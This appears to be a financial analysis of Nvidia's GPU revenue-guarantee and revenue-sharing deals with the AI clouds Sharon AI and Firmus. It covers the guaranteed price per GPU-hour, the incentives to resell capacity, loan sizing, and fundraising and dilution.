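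Other reported totals don't help much either. Sean cites a letter in which Firmus's directors put future contracts with large technology companies at $19.4 billion, while the offer document for the abandoned listing reportedly gave a figure of $72.8 billion. Part of the gap may come from Batam, where most tenants are not large technology companies. Much of the rest may come from the OpenAI contract, which Firmus signed after its financial year ended.

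Neither company's announcement discloses the guaranteed price, how they divide revenue above it, how many of the 170,000 GPUs are supported capacity, or whether the guarantee lasts as long as the partnership. Potential investors in the listing may have learned more than the public did. Sharon AI has published a six-year term and a $4.9 billion minimum for its agreement, but Firmus's terms can't be inferred from these figures. Firmus and Nvidia had good reasons to agree on different terms, since their partnership is two years longer and covers several generations of hardware in a different country, and Nvidia owns part of Firmus.

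### Two ways to run an AI cloud

Firmus and Sharon AI differ in how they get space for their GPUs, but less than their usual descriptions suggest. Firmus usually says it designs and builds its own campuses, whereas Sharon AI rents space in other companies' buildings.

| | Firmus | Sharon AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Private, with Nvidia among the shareholders | Listed on Nasdaq |
| Latest revenue | $50.8m, year to June 2026 | $2.2m, first half of 2026 |
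| Nvidia-backed capacity | Batam, up to 360 MW (supported part not disclosed) | Australia, 72 MW |
| GPUs | Up to 170,000, several generations | Up to 40,000 GB300s |
| Length of Nvidia deal | Through 2034 | 6 years |
| Buildings | DayOne is constructing Batam; CDC owns the Melbourne hall | Rented halls, mostly NEXTDC's |
| Technical design | Its own HyperCube, matched to DSX | DSX, in landlords' halls |

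In Melbourne, Firmus is a tenant, much like Sharon AI. In Batam, Firmus chose the design but DayOne is constructing the building, and the announcement doesn't make clear which of them will own it. If DayOne does, Firmus will have a purpose-built hall but the same shortage of collateral as Sharon AI. The arrangement in Launceston may be different.

Designing the campus gives Firmus more control over what goes into it. New generations of GPUs tend to need more power and cooling in each rack, and a hall laid out for GB300s may need expensive changes before it can take their successors. Firmus can plan for Vera Rubin before construction begins. Sharon AI has to find a landlord with a suitable hall or persuade one to convert a hall, though it can also move to a newer one when a lease ends.

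Firmus's approach leaves it exposed to local delays, because all of its Nvidia-backed capacity is on one island, with one builder, and much of it hasn't been built yet. A late substation in Batam would delay all the capacity that depends on it. Sharon AI has spread its contracts over 12 sites, so a delay by one landlord would do less damage to its business as a whole. But its Nvidia programme seems to be mostly in Melbourne, and is nearly as exposed as Firmus's.

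Dividing power by the number of GPUs gives a quick check on whether the published plans make sense. Batam's 360 megawatts for 170,000 GPUs is about 2.1 kilowatts per GPU, and Sharon AI's 72 megawatts for 40,000 GPUs is 1.8 kilowatts. If the 18,400 GPUs in Bloomberg's report are the ones in CDC's hall, Melbourne's figure is about 2.3 kilowatts.

The difference in power per GPU does not show that Sharon AI's site is more efficient. A megawatt figure can mean the power that reaches the computers or the power that the whole site draws, including cooling, and companies rarely specify which in their announcements. If Sharon AI counted only the power reaching its computers and Firmus counted the whole site's, overheads of 18% would explain the entire gap. Storage, networking and ordinary processors also use power, in proportions that depend on the customer. Batam will mix generations of GPU that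 draw different amounts, and some of its power may go to Vera machines that have no GPUs. Both GPU counts are maximums, so if either company fills its site with fewer, its power per GPU will be higher. Dividing power by the number of GPUs is still useful for catching larger errors. A result of half a kilowatt per GPU would suggest that someone had divided the power of a single phase by the GPUs of a whole campus, and a result of ten kilowatts would suggest the reverse.

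## Reading the contract: the guaranteed price and the shared revenue

Sharon AI's deal with Nvidia is a cloud contract in which Nvidia is the customer. The companies signed it on 8 June 2026, four days before Sharon AI announced it. It consists of a Master Cloud Services Agreement, which sets general rules for whatever Nvidia buys from Sharon AI, and Order Form 1, which covers this purchase. Further order forms could follow under the same rules. On the August call, Manning described the 72 megawatts as "initial" and said Sharon AI might get to expand the programme if it performs well on the first 40,000 GPUs.

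Sharon AI's June announcement instead described the company as selling cloud services to startups, enterprises and researchers. Both descriptions are correct, because Nvidia reserves the capacity but other customers can rent it. Nishball and colleagues write that neither Nvidia nor the AI clouds in the programme intend to use the guarantee. Nvidia had made a similar promise to CoreWeave. Their contract obliges Nvidia to buy any capacity CoreWeave's customers leave unused through 2032, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025).

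### The conditions on Nvidia's promise

Sharon AI's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes several terms that affect how much Nvidia will actually pay.

The agreement runs for six years. Sharon AI delivers the GPUs in phases, but all the phases end on the same date, so a GPU in the last phase earns the guaranteed price for less time than one in the first. On the call, Manning spoke of a guarantee for "the initial 6-year period of the hardware deployed", which could mean six full years for every GPU, but the filing's single end date is more precise. If that date stays fixed when deliveries are late, Sharon AI loses revenue instead of receiving it later. A month's delay to all 40,000 GPUs would then remove about 29 million GPU-hours, worth roughly $68 million at the average guaranteed price calculated below.

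Sharon AI must also keep the GPUs' availability, the share of time they are working and ready for customers to use, above set thresholds. Nvidia's promise therefore covers the risk of weak demand but not the risk of breakdowns. How much a missed threshold would hurt Sharon AI depends on the penalty. If Nvidia cut its payments in proportion, each percentage point of availability lost across the whole project would cost about $8 million a year, which Sharon AI could probably absorb. A right for Nvidia to cancel after repeated failures would be much more serious.

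Nvidia's share depends on what other customers pay, and Sharon AI bills those customers. The contract includes reporting and audit terms because Nvidia needs regular reports of those payments and a way to check them.

The termination terms determine whether the guarantee will still exist in a bad year, when Sharon AI would need it. The terms to check are the grounds on which Nvidia can end the contract, how long Sharon AI has to fix a problem first, and whether Nvidia would keep paying if Sharon AI became insolvent and another company took over the machines. A guarantee that ended with Sharon AI's insolvency would be worth much less to its lenders.

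### "Up to" $4.88 billion and "minimum revenue"

The filing values the agreement at up to $4.88 billion. On the August call, Manning rounded this to $4.9 billion and called it "minimum revenue", or an average of $817 million a year. Both descriptions can be right, because the total is a minimum price multiplied by a maximum number of GPU-hours. Sean's November analysis supports this reading, as it treats the $4.88 billion as revenue at the floor price.

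Sharon AI could earn more per GPU-hour than Nvidia has guaranteed, since other customers may pay more, but it could also supply fewer GPU-hours. If it deployed only 30,000 GPUs and the price per GPU stayed the same, the guaranteed total would fall to $3.66 billion. Late deliveries and missed availability thresholds could reduce it further. So $4.88 billion is Sharon AI's minimum revenue only if it installs everything on schedule and keeps it running. It is also about the most Nvidia might have to pay under this order form, before subtracting anything it recovers by using the GPUs or renting them out.

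When Sharon AI announces new customers for these GPUs, adding the full value of their contracts to its total contract value would count the same GPU-hours twice. Manning told analysts to expect some "recontracting" of the capacity, and mentioned customers asking for about 5,000 GPUs each. If one of them signed for 5,000 GPUs for five years at $4.00 per GPU-hour, the contract would be worth $876 million. About $508 million of that is already in the $4.88 billion, because Nvidia has guaranteed it. The other $368 million would be new, but Sharon AI would have to share it with Nvidia. If Nvidia's share were between 25% and 50%, Sharon AI's own expected revenue would rise by between $184 million and $276 million.

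### The average guaranteed price

If Nvidia paid for all 40,000 GPUs for every hour of the six years, it would pay for about 2.1 billion GPU-hours. Dividing $4.88 billion by that number gives an average guaranteed price of about $2.32 per GPU-hour.

This is probably slightly too low, because the term ends on the same date for every GPU, including those delivered later. Manning expected Sharon AI to deploy the GPUs over the first half of 2027 and to be billing for all of them by the third quarter. If they arrive evenly over six months and the six years start with the first delivery, the average GPU will run for 5.75 years, and the same total implies about $2.42. An average of 5.5 years would imply $2.53.

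All of these are well below the $4.16 that the AI platform agreed to pay for B300s. The prices aren't perfectly comparable, because the B300 and GB300 use the same generation of GPU in different systems, Nvidia's contract is much larger and a year longer, and the contracts may include different amounts of storage. But these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40%. Most of the gap is probably because Nvidia's price is a promised minimum and the platform's is a market price.

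The risk that a customer won't pay also explains some of the gap. To protect Sharon AI against that risk, ESDS must provide $140 million of bank-backed security, about 11% of its contract's value, according to Capital Brief's *Sharon AI shares surge on USD1.25b GPU cloud deal, Canva customer reveal*. Nvidia is much less likely to fail to pay, so Sharon AI could reasonably accept a lower price from it.

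Sharon AI's average also looks low compared with what other AI clouds may get. Nishball and colleagues illustrate the programme with an average guaranteed price of $2.36, which they place at the lower end of the range, and they expect most AI clouds to negotiate more. Sharon AI was very small when it signed and among the first to do so, so it may have had little bargaining power. It may also have accepted a lower guaranteed price in exchange for keeping more of the revenue above it, but the split is undisclosed.

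The guaranteed price can vary from year to year. In Nishball and colleagues' example, it starts at $3.68 in the first year and averages only about $2.10 over the other five. A declining price makes sense because older GPUs usually rent for less once newer ones arrive. If Sharon AI's price follows a similar pattern, the average overstates the company's protection in the later years, when it is most likely to need that protection. A month's delay to all the GPUs at the start would also cost more, about $107 million instead of $68 million, because the lost hours would be priced at $3.68.

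### What Nvidia takes a share of

Manning explained the payment rule on the August call because, he said, some commentators had misunderstood it. He called the guaranteed price "a floor, not a ceiling". If Sharon AI finds a customer who pays more, it keeps all of the guaranteed price and shares only the revenue above it with Nvidia.

Nvidia's July post is looser. It says that Nvidia earns "a share of the cloud revenue on the supported capacity", which could mean a share of every dollar. Press accounts differ as well. The State of AI's *Nvidia to Take a Cut of Some Customers' Sales* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described an AI cloud giving Nvidia a slice of its top line, meaning its total revenue. (It also reported that some people at Nvidia call the programme the "AI Compute Partnership", so the abbreviation AICP probably came from Nvidia and not from Sharon AI.)

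Suppose Nvidia's share is 25% and a customer pays $4.00 per GPU-hour. Under Manning's rule, Nvidia gets 25% of the $1.68 above the guaranteed price, or $0.42. If it took 25% of the full price, it would get $1.00. Across 40,000 GPUs, taking a share of the full price would cost Sharon AI another $203 million a year.

Manning's version is almost certainly right. A share of all revenue would undermine the guarantee, because Sharon AI would keep only $1.74 from a customer who paid exactly the guaranteed price, and would do better to leave the GPUs to Nvidia. Nishball and colleagues described the same rule as Manning a month before the call, and Jander (2026) also wrote, in *What's Up with NVIDIA's Latest Financial Model?*, that Nvidia shares in revenue above the guaranteed level. These accounts describe the programme in general, so Firmus's contract probably uses the same rule with different numbers.

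It's less clear how Sharon AI and Nvidia measure incremental revenue. EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s Neocloud Deals Link Capacity Purchases to Revenue Sharing* (2026) reported that in some agreements the sharing starts once revenue passes a set threshold. The results can be very different depending on whether a threshold applies to each GPU or to the whole project.

Suppose customers rent only half of the 40,000 GPUs, at $4.00 per GPU-hour. If the contract treats each GPU separately, Nvidia pays $2.32 for every unrented one, and Sharon AI keeps $3.58 from every rented one (at a 25% share for Nvidia). Sharon AI then averages $2.95 per GPU-hour. If the contract pools all the GPUs, they bring in an average of $2.00, which is below the threshold, so Nvidia adds $0.32 and Sharon AI gets $2.32. In this case, Sharon AI would receive about $221 million a year more if the GPUs were treated separately.

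Manning's wording suggests the first method. He expects customers to rent "a significant portion" of the GPUs at prices above the minimum, and said Sharon AI would keep the full guaranteed price and share the increment "in those cases". But he was giving analysts a short explanation, and the contract's definition determines which method applies.

### Who receives what

The following example shows the payments at several resale prices. It rests on these assumptions:

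- The guaranteed price is $2.32 in every year.
- Nvidia's share of incremental revenue is 25% or 50%. Both figures are only illustrations, and the share stays the same throughout the contract.
- The contract treats each GPU separately.
- If a customer pays less than the guaranteed price, Nvidia makes up the difference.
- The annual figures assume that all 40,000 GPUs are running and in the same position for the whole year.

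| Customer pays per GPU-hour | Nvidia's share of the increment | Sharon AI receives | Nvidia receives or pays | Sharon AI, per year | Nvidia, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | 25% | $3.58 | Receives $0.42 | $1,254m | +$147m |
| $4.00 | 50% | $3.16 | Receives $0.84 | $1,107m | +$294m |
| $2.32 | Either | $2.32 | Nothing | $813m | $0 |
| $1.80 | Either | $2.32 | Pays $0.52 | $813m | −$182m |
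| No customer | Either | $2.32 | Pays $2.32 | $813m | −$813m |

The resale price of $4.00 is realistic for mid-2026. It is a little below the AI platform's $4.16, and Nishball and colleagues put the price of a GB300 on a six-year fixed contract at about the same level. When an analyst asked whether talks about the Nvidia-backed GPUs were also above $4, Manning did not directly confirm this, but pointed to that week's contract and said Sharon AI was seeing record prices for both the B300 and the GB300. Prices may have changed by the time the GPUs are running.

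At ESDS's price of about $3.48, Sharon AI would receive $3.19 or $2.90. The customer pays $0.52 less than in the first two rows, but Sharon AI loses only $0.39 or $0.26 of that, because Nvidia receives less too. Revenue sharing therefore reduces how much Sharon AI loses when rents fall, even before the guarantee takes effect, but it also reduces how much Sharon AI gains when rents rise.

The $1.80 row depends most on the assumptions. The contract may not let Sharon AI rent out a GPU below the guaranteed price and bill Nvidia for the difference. Nvidia might instead take the GPU for $2.32 and either use it or rent it to its own customer at $1.80. Sharon AI receives $2.32 either way. Nvidia's net cost is also the same if it rents the GPU out at $1.80, but it would have to find the customer itself.

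Sharon AI still has to pay for data centre space, electricity, staff and loans out of these amounts, so none of them is profit. Tom's Hardware reported that it has also pledged part of its income to another investor, Digital Alpha, through a separate revenue-share facility of up to $200 million. If Digital Alpha's share covers these GPUs, Sharon AI will keep less than the table shows.

### When Sharon AI gains from reselling

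At a price of $4.00 per GPU-hour, Sharon AI has a strong reason to find customers. Each GPU-hour it resells brings in $1.26 more than the guaranteed price if Nvidia's share is 25%, and $0.84 more if it is 50%. Across the whole project, that is $442 million or $294 million a year. Nishball and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud that rented everything to Nvidia at the guaranteed price would earn a return of about zero, or slightly less.

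The incentive to resell is much weaker near the guaranteed price. Serving many small customers costs more than serving Nvidia, because Sharon AI needs salespeople and support staff and will have some gaps between contracts. Suppose this adds $0.20 per GPU-hour. Reselling would then be worthwhile only above about $2.59 if Nvidia's share is 25%, or $2.72 if it is 50%. Below those prices, Sharon AI would do better to leave the GPUs to Nvidia, even when other customers would pay more than the guaranteed $2.32.

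If market rents fall below the guaranteed price, Sharon AI gains nothing directly from finding a customer, but a customer paying $1.80 would cut Nvidia's cost from $2.32 to $0.52. Sharon AI therefore has the least reason to look for customers when Nvidia most needs them, which is a weakness of the arrangement. A careful contract would require Sharon AI to make reasonable efforts to resell, or let Nvidia bring in customers itself.

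Sharon AI also sells GPU capacity that Nvidia doesn't back or take a share of. Once it has both kinds of GPU, it will usually prefer to put a new customer on one without Nvidia's backing. Those GPUs earn nothing when idle, so a customer paying $4.00 adds the full $4.00 to revenue. The same customer adds at most $1.26 on an Nvidia-backed GPU, because Nvidia is already paying for it. In August, Sharon AI was still giving priority to the Nvidia-backed GPUs, mainly because it could already promise customers a delivery date for them.

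Sharon AI could also reduce the revenue it shares when a customer buys both supported and unsupported GPUs. Manning said some customers were asking for 5,000 of the supported GPUs together with a promise of 5,000 or 10,000 more later. Suppose one of them buys 5,000 of each kind at an average of $4.00 per GPU-hour. If Sharon AI charges $4.00 for both, it shares $1.68 per GPU-hour on the supported half. If it charges $3.00 for the supported GPUs and $5.00 for the others, the customer pays the same total, but Sharon AI shares only $0.68. This would shift about $11 million a year from Nvidia to Sharon AI if Nvidia's share is 25%, and $22 million if it is 50%. Sharon AI could do something similar by charging less for GPUs and more for storage, if storage doesn't count towards incremental revenue. There is no sign that it plans to do either, but Nvidia's auditors would need to check for both, and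 they couldn't detect either from GPU prices on the supported capacity alone.

The guarantee also makes risky customers more attractive to Sharon AI. If a startup failed after two years, Sharon AI would fall back on the guaranteed $2.32 rather than be left with idle machines, provided Nvidia's commitment resumes when a customer defaults. Sharon AI can therefore accept a weaker customer who pays a high price and leave Nvidia with part of the risk. Nvidia wants this to some extent, since the programme is meant for such customers, but the two companies may disagree about how much risk is reasonable.

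### Why Nvidia wants a high resale price

Nvidia earns money from its revenue share only when customers pay more than the guaranteed price, and it earns more as the rent rises. A high rent also makes Nvidia less likely to have to pay for the GPUs itself. Nvidia benefits indirectly too, because an AI cloud that expects $4.00 an hour can pay more for its hardware than one that expects $2.50. Manning said this gives Nvidia a reason to help Sharon AI provide a good service and find customers who pay higher rates.

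Nvidia's interest in high rents conflicts somewhat with its stated aim of opening up access for startups, which want low rents. The conflict may be small while GPUs are scarce, because many startups can't get them at any reasonable price.

Nvidia and Sharon AI may also prefer different contract lengths. Nishball and colleagues write that Nvidia wants more short rentals, which cost more per GPU-hour. They estimate that a one-year GB300 rental initially costs $6.75 per GPU-hour. If the guaranteed price that year is $3.68 and Nvidia takes 40% of the revenue above it, Nvidia gets $1.23 per GPU-hour and the AI cloud keeps $5.52. Over six years of one-year rentals, at prices that fall each year, Nvidia takes an average of about 18% of the revenue.

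Sharon AI was aiming for contracts of three to five years, which bring in less at first than shorter ones but lock in the price for longer. Under the table's assumptions and a 25% share for Nvidia, a customer who pays $4.00 for three years and then leaves gives Sharon AI an average of $2.95 over the six years if nobody replaces it. If the customer stays for five years instead, the average is $3.37. The longer contract is also better for Nvidia in this case, because it collects its share for two more years and pays for one idle year instead of three. Short contracts suit Nvidia better only if rents stay high or Sharon AI can keep finding new customers.

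According to The State of AI, Nvidia's share also tapers over the life of the contract. If Sharon AI's guaranteed price declines too, fixed-price contracts become less profitable for Nvidia. With a guaranteed price of $3.68 in the first year, when Nvidia's share is largest, a customer paying a steady $4.00 would generate only $0.32 of incremental revenue per GPU-hour. In later years, the incremental revenue would average about $1.90, but Nvidia would get a smaller share of it. One-year rentals would give Nvidia much more at the start, which may be another reason it wants them.

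## Paying for the GPUs: what the guarantee adds to outright purchase

Nvidia's guarantee doesn't pay for any GPUs, and Sharon AI's filing on the agreement says the company still has to find the financing. A rough calculation suggests that Sharon AI could borrow about $1.8 billion towards its 40,000 GB300s with the guarantee, while a cautious lender would advance only about $1 billion without it. Shareholders would have to provide the rest, which is at least $1 billion in either case.

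### What the machines cost

Nvidia doesn't publish a list price for the GB300, so the best guide is what Sharon AI expects to spend. MarketBeat, covering the company's May earnings call, put its all-in capital cost at about $39 million per megawatt. Sharon AI rents its data halls, so this presumably covers GPUs, networking, storage and CPUs, with little or no construction. That comes to $2.8 billion for 72 megawatts, or about $70,000 per GPU.

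The figure is older than the Nvidia agreement, and most of Sharon AI's contracts in May were for B300s. The true cost of the GB300s could easily be 20% higher or lower, between $2.2 billion and $3.4 billion.

At the end of 2025 Sharon AI had $71 million in cash, enough for about 1,000 of the 40,000 GPUs. Its revenue for the first half of 2026, $2.2 million, would have bought about 30. By the end of June, new money from investors had raised its cash to $1.86 billion, enough for about 26,500 of the GPUs without borrowing. But by early August Sharon AI had also promised 48 megawatts to customers other than Nvidia, and at $39 million per megawatt those clusters would cost $1.87 billion. Its cash could roughly cover those clusters or pay for most of Nvidia's project, but not both.

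### From guaranteed revenue to a loan

On the August call, Manning said lenders like Nvidia's commitment because they "can bank the guaranteed revenues in their models". The model for a loan of this kind is fairly simple:

1. **Revenue.** At the average guaranteed price of about $2.32 per GPU-hour, 40,000 GPUs earn $813 million a year.
2. **Operating costs.** Suppose the data centre space costs $150 million a year, electricity $60 million, and staff, repairs and insurance $40 million. These figures are assumptions, because Sharon AI's leases are private. They leave $563 million.
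3. **Coverage ratio.** This is the cash left after operating costs, divided by the interest and principal due that year. Lenders want it above 1 so that they still get paid if something goes wrong. At a ratio of 1.3, Sharon AI can owe at most $433 million a year.
4. **Loan.** At 7% interest, payments of $433 million a year for five years repay a loan of $1.78 billion.

The loan would cover 63% of the $2.8 billion, leaving Sharon AI to find $1.03 billion. It would also end a year before the guarantee, so the lender would have extra time if payments fell behind. With a coverage ratio of 1.3, revenue could fall 16% short, for example because of breakdowns, before Sharon AI missed a payment.

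The 7% rate assumes that lenders treat Nvidia's guarantee much like one from another very strong company. *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Lambda, an American AI cloud, borrowed $1 billion in October 2026 at a fixed 6.78%, backed by two customers with investment-grade credit ratings. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the rate on CoreWeave's debt at 7% where Meta's contract supported it. Fermi, a data centre developer, paid between 12.3% and 16.9% on loans secured only on turbines and other equipment.

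The size of the loan depends more on operating costs than on the interest rate. At 9.95% interest, the same payments would repay $1.64 billion, about $130 million less. Each extra $10 million a year in operating costs reduces the loan by about $32 million, so if those costs were $350 million a year instead of $250 million, Sharon AI could borrow only about $1.46 billion. If the guaranteed price started at $3.68 and then fell, with the same six-year average, the loan could be slightly larger, at about $1.9 billion, but the lender would want much of it back in the first year.

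The guarantee alone gives shareholders little reason to invest. At the guaranteed price, they would get about $130 million a year after debt payments for five years and $563 million in the sixth, on an investment of $1.03 billion. Their return would be under 4% a year, before tax and head-office costs and excluding any value left in the GPUs. This is close to Nishball and colleagues' estimate that an AI cloud renting all its capacity to Nvidia earns about nothing. Shareholders therefore need Sharon AI to resell the capacity for more than the guaranteed price that lenders can rely on.

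### The same GPUs without a guarantee

Now suppose Sharon AI buys the same machines without Nvidia's guarantee or any customer contracts longer than a year. It can charge the market price, so it starts with more revenue than the guarantee would give, but the lender has to worry about revenue in later years. The table shows what a cautious lender and an optimistic one might lend over five years, assuming the same operating costs.

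| | Nvidia's guarantee | No guarantee, cautious lender | No guarantee, optimistic lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per GPU-hour, year 1 | $2.32 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Fall in price each year | None | 25% | 15% |
| GPUs rented | All | 80% | 90% |
| Cash after operating costs, year 1 | $563m | $871m | $1,011m |
| Cash after operating costs, year 5 | $563m | $105m | $408m |
| Coverage ratio | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
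| Interest rate | 7% | 11% | 10% |
| Loan | $1.78bn | $0.97bn | $1.81bn |
| Left for shareholders to fund | $1.03bn | $1.84bn | $1.00bn |

Without the guarantee, Sharon AI would need about $800 million more from its shareholders if its lender were cautious. Alternatively, it could buy fewer GPUs. The $1.03 billion that covers its share of the cost of all 40,000 GPUs with the guarantee would cover its share for only about 22,500 without it.

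The optimistic lender would advance as much as one relying on Nvidia's guarantee. So the value of the guarantee depends heavily on what lenders expect GPUs to rent for in three or four years, and nobody knows what those rents will be. If the cautious lender expected prices to fall by 35% a year instead of 25%, the loan would shrink to about $760 million, and by the fifth year the rent would no longer cover the operating costs. Many lenders would probably refuse to lend on those terms to a company with $2.2 million of revenue. Lenders may have been more willing to lend to CoreWeave, whose $2.6 billion loan in August 2026 runs for about five years although the customer contracts behind it average three (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). But CoreWeave is a much larger company and guaranteed that loan itself. Its lenders still financed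 only 70% of the cost of the GPUs, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

Sharon AI pays for the extra borrowing by giving up some of its future revenue. If it resold everything at $4.00 and Nvidia took 25% of the incremental revenue, Nvidia would collect about $147 million a year. That is about 18% a year on the extra $800 million, on top of the interest. This would be very expensive for a loan alone, but the guarantee also insures Sharon AI against low rents.

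### What Sharon AI raised

Sharon AI had begun raising money well before it signed with Nvidia in June 2026:

| Date | Source | Amount | What the investors or lenders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Convertible notes | About $100m | Debt they can exchange for shares |
| January 2026 | USD.AI | Up to $500m | Interest and a claim on the GPUs |
| January 2026 | Digital Alpha | Up to $200m | A share of revenue |
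| February 2026 | Nasdaq listing | $125m | Shares |
| Early 2026 | Sale of the Texas joint venture | About $74m | Sharon AI's half share |
| April 2026 | Convertible notes led by Oaktree | $350m | 6% interest, or shares |
| June 2026 | Private placement | About $900m | Shares, and warrants that work much like shares |
| June 2026 | Convertible notes | $700m | 4.75% interest, or shares |
| October 2026 | GPU-backed debt | $356m | 9.95% interest and a claim on GPUs |

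The two January facilities look large but seem to have supplied no cash by the end of June. USD.AI lends against GPUs with money from holders of stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold the value of a dollar). The loans are non-recourse, so if Sharon AI fails to repay, the lender can take the GPUs but can't claim the rest of the business (Miller 2026, *Sharon AI Expands Its Strategic Collaboration with Nvidia*). Sharon AI planned to draw only $65 million at first, according to BriefGlance's *Sharon AI Secures $500M Debt Facility for GPU-Backed AI Infrastructure Expansion*. Its cash-flow statement for the first half of 2026 lists money from shares, warrants and convertible notes, but no other new borrowing.

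Excluding those two facilities, Sharon AI raised about $650 million before the Nvidia agreement. It had only $164 million in cash at the end of March, according to Quartr's *SharonAI (SHAZ) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026), so the Oaktree notes a month later made a large difference. The notes and the listing together would have paid for about 12 megawatts of machines. In June, Sharon AI raised another $1.6 billion in a single transaction.

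The Nvidia agreement probably helped Sharon AI raise money in June, since it signed the agreement that same month. The terms were also much better than in April. BriefGlance's *Sharon AI Secures $350 Million Convertible Note Offering* puts the conversion price of April's Oaktree notes at about $48.24, a 20% premium, which implies a share price of about $40. In June, investors paid $68.73 per share. At the April share price, Sharon AI would have had to issue 22.4 million shares and warrants to raise $900 million, instead of 13.1 million. The interest rate on its convertible notes also fell, from 6% to 4.75%. Some of the improvement may instead be due to the $950 million customer contract Sharon AI announced in May and to a strong market for AI shares.

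Borrowing against the GPUs has gone more slowly. In August, Manning said that debt talks were "very advanced" and that lenders had finished their technical checks. On 1 October, Sharon AI announced the $356 million loan. Sina Finance's *SHARONAI：SHARON AI获得3.56亿美元GPU* (2026) reported that the loan supports the company's plan to deploy more than 68,000 GPUs by mid-2027. The loan is only about a fifth of what the guarantee might support. Its 9.95% rate is close to what CoreWeave pays on ordinary bonds, and far above the rates on loans that rely on Meta or on Lambda's investment-grade customers. The loan may be for a different customer's cluster. If it is for the Nvidia project, the guarantee has reduced Sharon AI's borrowing costs much less than the calculation above assumes.

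Sharon AI needs a larger loan to finish what it has promised. At $39 million per megawatt, the 120 megawatts it had under contract in August would cost about $4.7 billion. It had raised about $2.2 billion since December. A loan of $1.8 billion against Nvidia's guarantee would leave it about $700 million short. The October loan covers half of that, and customers' deposits could cover the rest, although Sharon AI can't use all of them straight away. By the end of September, it had $1.39 billion of equipment and construction in progress, according to Sean, so it was spending quickly.

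### What shareholders and noteholders gave up

The number of Class A shares in Sharon AI tripled in six months, from 11.8 million at the end of 2025 to 35.7 million at the end of June. It will rise further, because the June investors received 6.4 million pre-funded warrants. They have already paid almost the full share price for these and can exchange them for shares when they choose. The Oaktree notes can be converted into about 7.3 million shares. Assuming a conversion price 25% above the June share price, the June notes can be converted into another 8.1 million.

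That would make about 57.5 million shares in all, which is an upper estimate because investors may already have exchanged some of the warrants and notes by the end of June. Someone who owned 1% of the company at the end of 2025 and bought no more would then own about 0.2%. Early shareholders have not necessarily lost by this, since 0.2% of a company with $1.9 billion in cash is worth more than 1% of one with $71 million.

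Sharon AI lost $430 million in the second quarter, of which $400 million came from revaluing its convertible notes after its share price rose. At the June price of $68.73, for example, the $350 million of Oaktree notes could have been converted into shares worth about $499 million. The revaluation took no cash out of the company, but part of the gain in the company's value went to noteholders instead of existing shareholders.

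The convertible notes also restrict future borrowing by limiting Sharon AI's secured debt to $25 million. The limit protects noteholders, who have no claim on particular machines and might recover little if Sharon AI failed after pledging all its GPUs to other lenders. A $1.8 billion loan against the Nvidia project would be about 70 times the limit, and the October loan was already 14 times the limit. Limits like this usually have exceptions, most often for loans that a separate subsidiary takes out to buy equipment and secures only on that equipment. Either such an exception applied in October or the noteholders consented. An exception would probably cover the next loan too, but if the noteholders consented, Sharon AI would have to ask them again.

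Sharon AI already owes about $90 million a year in interest on its April and June notes and its October loan, while Sean reports revenue of $9.9 million for the third quarter. Until more clusters bring in revenue, the company is paying much of that interest out of money it has raised. A loan of $1.78 billion at 7% would add about $10 million a month in interest once fully drawn, even if the GPUs were not yet bringing in revenue.

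### Firmus raised $10 billion before the Nvidia deal

Firmus already had its $10 billion debt facility for Project Southgate when it agreed to share revenue with Nvidia. Reuters' *Australian AI infrastructure developer Firmus lands $10 billion debt package* (2026) reported that Firmus completed the facility in February 2026 with money from Blackstone and Coatue. The Blackstone lenders include Blackstone's credit and insurance arm, according to Allens (2026), the law firm that advised them.

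Firmus also raised A$330 million in equity in September 2025, A$500 million two months later, and another A$100 million from the Australian company Maas Group early in 2026, according to Capital Brief's *Firmus lands $14b debt facility led by Blackstone, Coatue*. Bloomberg reported that the $505 million share sale in April valued Firmus at $5.5 billion. Nvidia's purchase of shares in that sale, unlike its guarantee, gave Firmus cash, much of which Firmus is likely to spend on Nvidia's GPUs.

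So an AI cloud can raise money on this scale without a revenue guarantee. However, a debt facility only sets the maximum a company can borrow, and lenders normally release the money in stages as the borrower signs customers and installs machines. Firmus had Meta as a customer for its Melbourne site. At Sharon AI's cost per megawatt, $10 billion would equip about 250 megawatts, about twice the 126 megawatts that Firmus now has running or planned in Australia. Firmus may therefore leave some of the facility unused unless the lenders let it spend the money outside Australia.

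Batam is a much bigger project. At the same cost per megawatt, 360 megawatts of machines would cost about $14 billion, and Firmus's accounts already show the $8.3 billion commitment to buy chips. The loan and bond package it was discussing in November, worth up to $4 billion, would cover less than half of that commitment. It's hard to say how much of the package depends on Nvidia, because Firmus hasn't disclosed its guaranteed price or how many GPUs the guarantee covers. At Sharon AI's guaranteed price, lenders would advance roughly $44,000 per supported GPU, so a $4 billion package would require Nvidia to support about 90,000 GPUs, slightly more than half the campus's maximum. That number would be lower if operating costs were lower in Indonesia or if lenders counted some of the tenants' rent.

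Even after Nvidia announces that it intends to support a project, lenders may also wait for the details of its promise before they release any money. According to Cape Fear Advisors, a $3.1 billion loan to ZanKore was still on hold in early December because the terms of a contract for Nvidia to take ZanKore's unsold capacity were unfinished.

### What the guarantee adds

Sharon AI's ordinary contracts are a fairer comparison than GPUs with no long-term customers. ESDS agreed to pay about $250 million a year for five years for some 8,200 GPUs. If each cost as much to buy and run as a GB300, the purchase would come to about $576 million, and the contract would leave about $199 million a year for lenders and shareholders after running costs. Even a cautious lender that wanted a coverage ratio of 2 and 11% interest would lend about $367 million, or 64% of the purchase cost, which is almost exactly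 the same share as with Nvidia's guarantee.

A five-year contract at a market price can therefore support as much debt per dollar of hardware as Nvidia's guarantee, provided the lender believes the customer will probably pay. ESDS pays 50% more per GPU-hour than Nvidia has guaranteed, which makes up for its weaker credit and leaves more for shareholders. For customers like ESDS, which sign for five years and can provide security from a bank, the guarantee adds little and would cost Sharon AI part of the rent.

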